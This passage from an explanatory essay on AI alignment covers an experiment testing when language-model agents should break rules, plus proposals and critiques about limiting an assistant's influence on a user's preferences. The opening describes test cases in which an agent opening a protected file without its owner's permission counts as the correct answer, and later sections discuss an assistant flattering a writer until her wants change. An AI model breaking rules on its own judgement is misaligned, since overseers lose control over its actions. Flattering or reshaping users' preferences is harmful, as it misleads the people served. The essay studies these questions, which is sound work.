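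They also tested whether language models could follow their approach. They wrote 240 cases in which an AI agent had to decide whether to break a rule, such as opening a protected file when its owner was unreachable. In the 120 easy cases, following the rule was best. In the 120 hard ones, breaking it would benefit everyone. Four models answered under different instructions:

| Instruction | Accuracy | Amount of text generated |
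|---|---|---|
| Apply the relevant rules | High in easy cases, low in hard ones | Small |
| Simulate a negotiation | Nearly perfect | Largest |
| First decide which method the case needs | High | In between |

The researchers used their own theory to decide which answers were correct. The experiment therefore shows that models can apply the theory and save effort in easy cases, but not that the people affected would have agreed with the answers. A fourth instruction, just to give a judgement, also produced fairly accurate answers with little effort, though it did worse in the hard cases.

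### The process that forms preferences

An assistant that flatters the writer every week may eventually change what she wants. Kanwal and Tran think alignment should mainly mean controlling this kind of influence, an approach they call constructive alignment. They divide preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of a person's identity, and abstract values. The writer may want praise today, aim to publish her novel, think of herself as a serious author, and value achievement. The layers can conflict, as her request and her rating do.

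On their proposal, the assistant would try to improve its estimate of her well-being over time, subject to five constraints:

- Inner coherence. It should not create too much conflict between the layers of her preferences.
- Reflective endorsement. She should not look back on the result with too much regret.
- Bounded influence. It should not change her preferences too much or too quickly.
- Epistemic integrity. It should not make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
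- Empowerment. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her future options open.

To limit an AI assistant's influence on a user's preferences, Kanwal and Tran compare her expected preferences with those she would have under some baseline, such as little or no intervention. Suppose her desire for praise, on a scale from 0 to 100, would stay at 40 without an assistant but rise to 45, 55 and 65 over three months with a flattering one. The monthly gaps are 5, 15 and 25, for a total of 45. If the limits were 20 in any month and 30 in total, the assistant would exceed both.

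The result depends on the baseline. Compared with a friend who praised everything she wrote, the assistant's influence might look harmless. Kanwal and Tran accept that the right baseline varies, and suggest that for education it might be a human tutor. They also acknowledge that no intervention is a poor baseline when someone is already heading for harm, as in addiction.

Reflective endorsement may not rule out flattery. A writer who has come to depend on praise may be glad that the assistant flattered her, just as Bob was glad to have become a conspiracy theorist. Epistemic integrity protects her better. If the flattery leads her to believe that publishers will probably accept a manuscript they will almost certainly reject, the assistant has made her beliefs less accurate, whether or not she is pleased. But this constraint covers only factual errors, so it doesn't apply to questions such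 as whether her prose is beautiful.

Constructive alignment doesn't require preferences to be complete or stable, but the assistant has to measure how they change. If the writer's score rises from 40 to 65, the assistant must be able to distinguish a real change in her preference from the effect of rewording the question. Kanwal and Tran don't report an experiment, and they leave open how to measure the layers and where to set the limits. They think simpler models of preference may be enough for systems with little influence, so the full approach would suit a long-term companion better than a tool for booking trains.

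### Whether the alternatives avoid the problem

People have to supply the values, standards and limits on influence, and their answers about these may be as unstable as their preferences. In Hall and colleagues' experiment, many people accepted reversed statements of their own moral opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues extend their doubts to constitutional AI, a method that trains a language model to follow written principles. Kanwal and Tran themselves think that asking about a preference influences it.

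The same worry applies to the moral graph. Klingefjord and colleagues report that participants came away with a better idea of what was important to them. They may have discovered values they already held, or the interviewer may have helped create new ones.

Contractualism also depends partly on preferences. Levine and colleagues define mutual benefit in terms of people's preferences or welfare, although they say other definitions could work. To simulate a negotiation about the writer's reviews, an assistant would need to know how much she gains from frankness and how much from praise, which is the original problem.

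One reply is that people can inspect values and standards more easily than preferences. If the writer reads a card that recommends "criticism the writer can use", she can object that it leaves out encouragement. A rating of 9 for a flattering review contains no standard for her to correct. Klingefjord and colleagues emphasise this advantage and want users to be able to trace a model's answer back to the values behind it. But inspection helps only if people notice what is wrong, and the participants who defended reversed opinions missed the reversal even with the statements in front of them.

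A stronger reply is that an agreement doesn't have to reveal views people already held, so it hasn't failed if they form their views while negotiating. The order of votes and the wording of a bill can affect what a parliament decides, yet the law can still have authority because the parliament followed a fair procedure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly base the authority of an AI system's standards on fair and impartial agreement. But whoever writes the agenda or the interview questions has power, so the procedure must prevent them from steering the result.

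This reply works much better for real agreements than for simulated ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that when a real agreement is impossible or impractical, an AI system could follow standards that people would accept. But then nobody has taken part in a procedure that could give the standards authority. The system only predicts what people would say, and its prediction depends on how it simulates the discussion.

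The alternatives would also be better targets if people's values were more stable than their choices. Kanwal and Tran cite research finding that people in many cultures organise their values around similar dimensions, such as security, achievement and benevolence. They also cite Ronald Inglehart's argument that people form their core values early in life, so a society's values change mainly as new generations replace old ones. The political surveys and studies of risk also found that people's general leanings were steadier than their answers to particular questions.

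Some of this stability probably comes from averaging, because measures of general values often combine many answers. Some may also come from people rarely examining their values. In 1998 the psychologists Gregory Maio and James Olson found that people who had to give reasons for certain values often changed how important they rated them. This matters for the moral graph, which relies on asking people to explain what they care about. Klingefjord and colleagues could test its reliability by interviewing the same people twice, with differently worded questions, and checking whether the same values and judgements of wisdom emerged.

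Even very stable values would leave many decisions open. The writer may value both honesty and kindness for the rest of her life without a fixed view of how much of one she would give up for the other. An assistant guided by these values could avoid lying to her or being cruel, but it would still have to ask how much criticism she wanted today.
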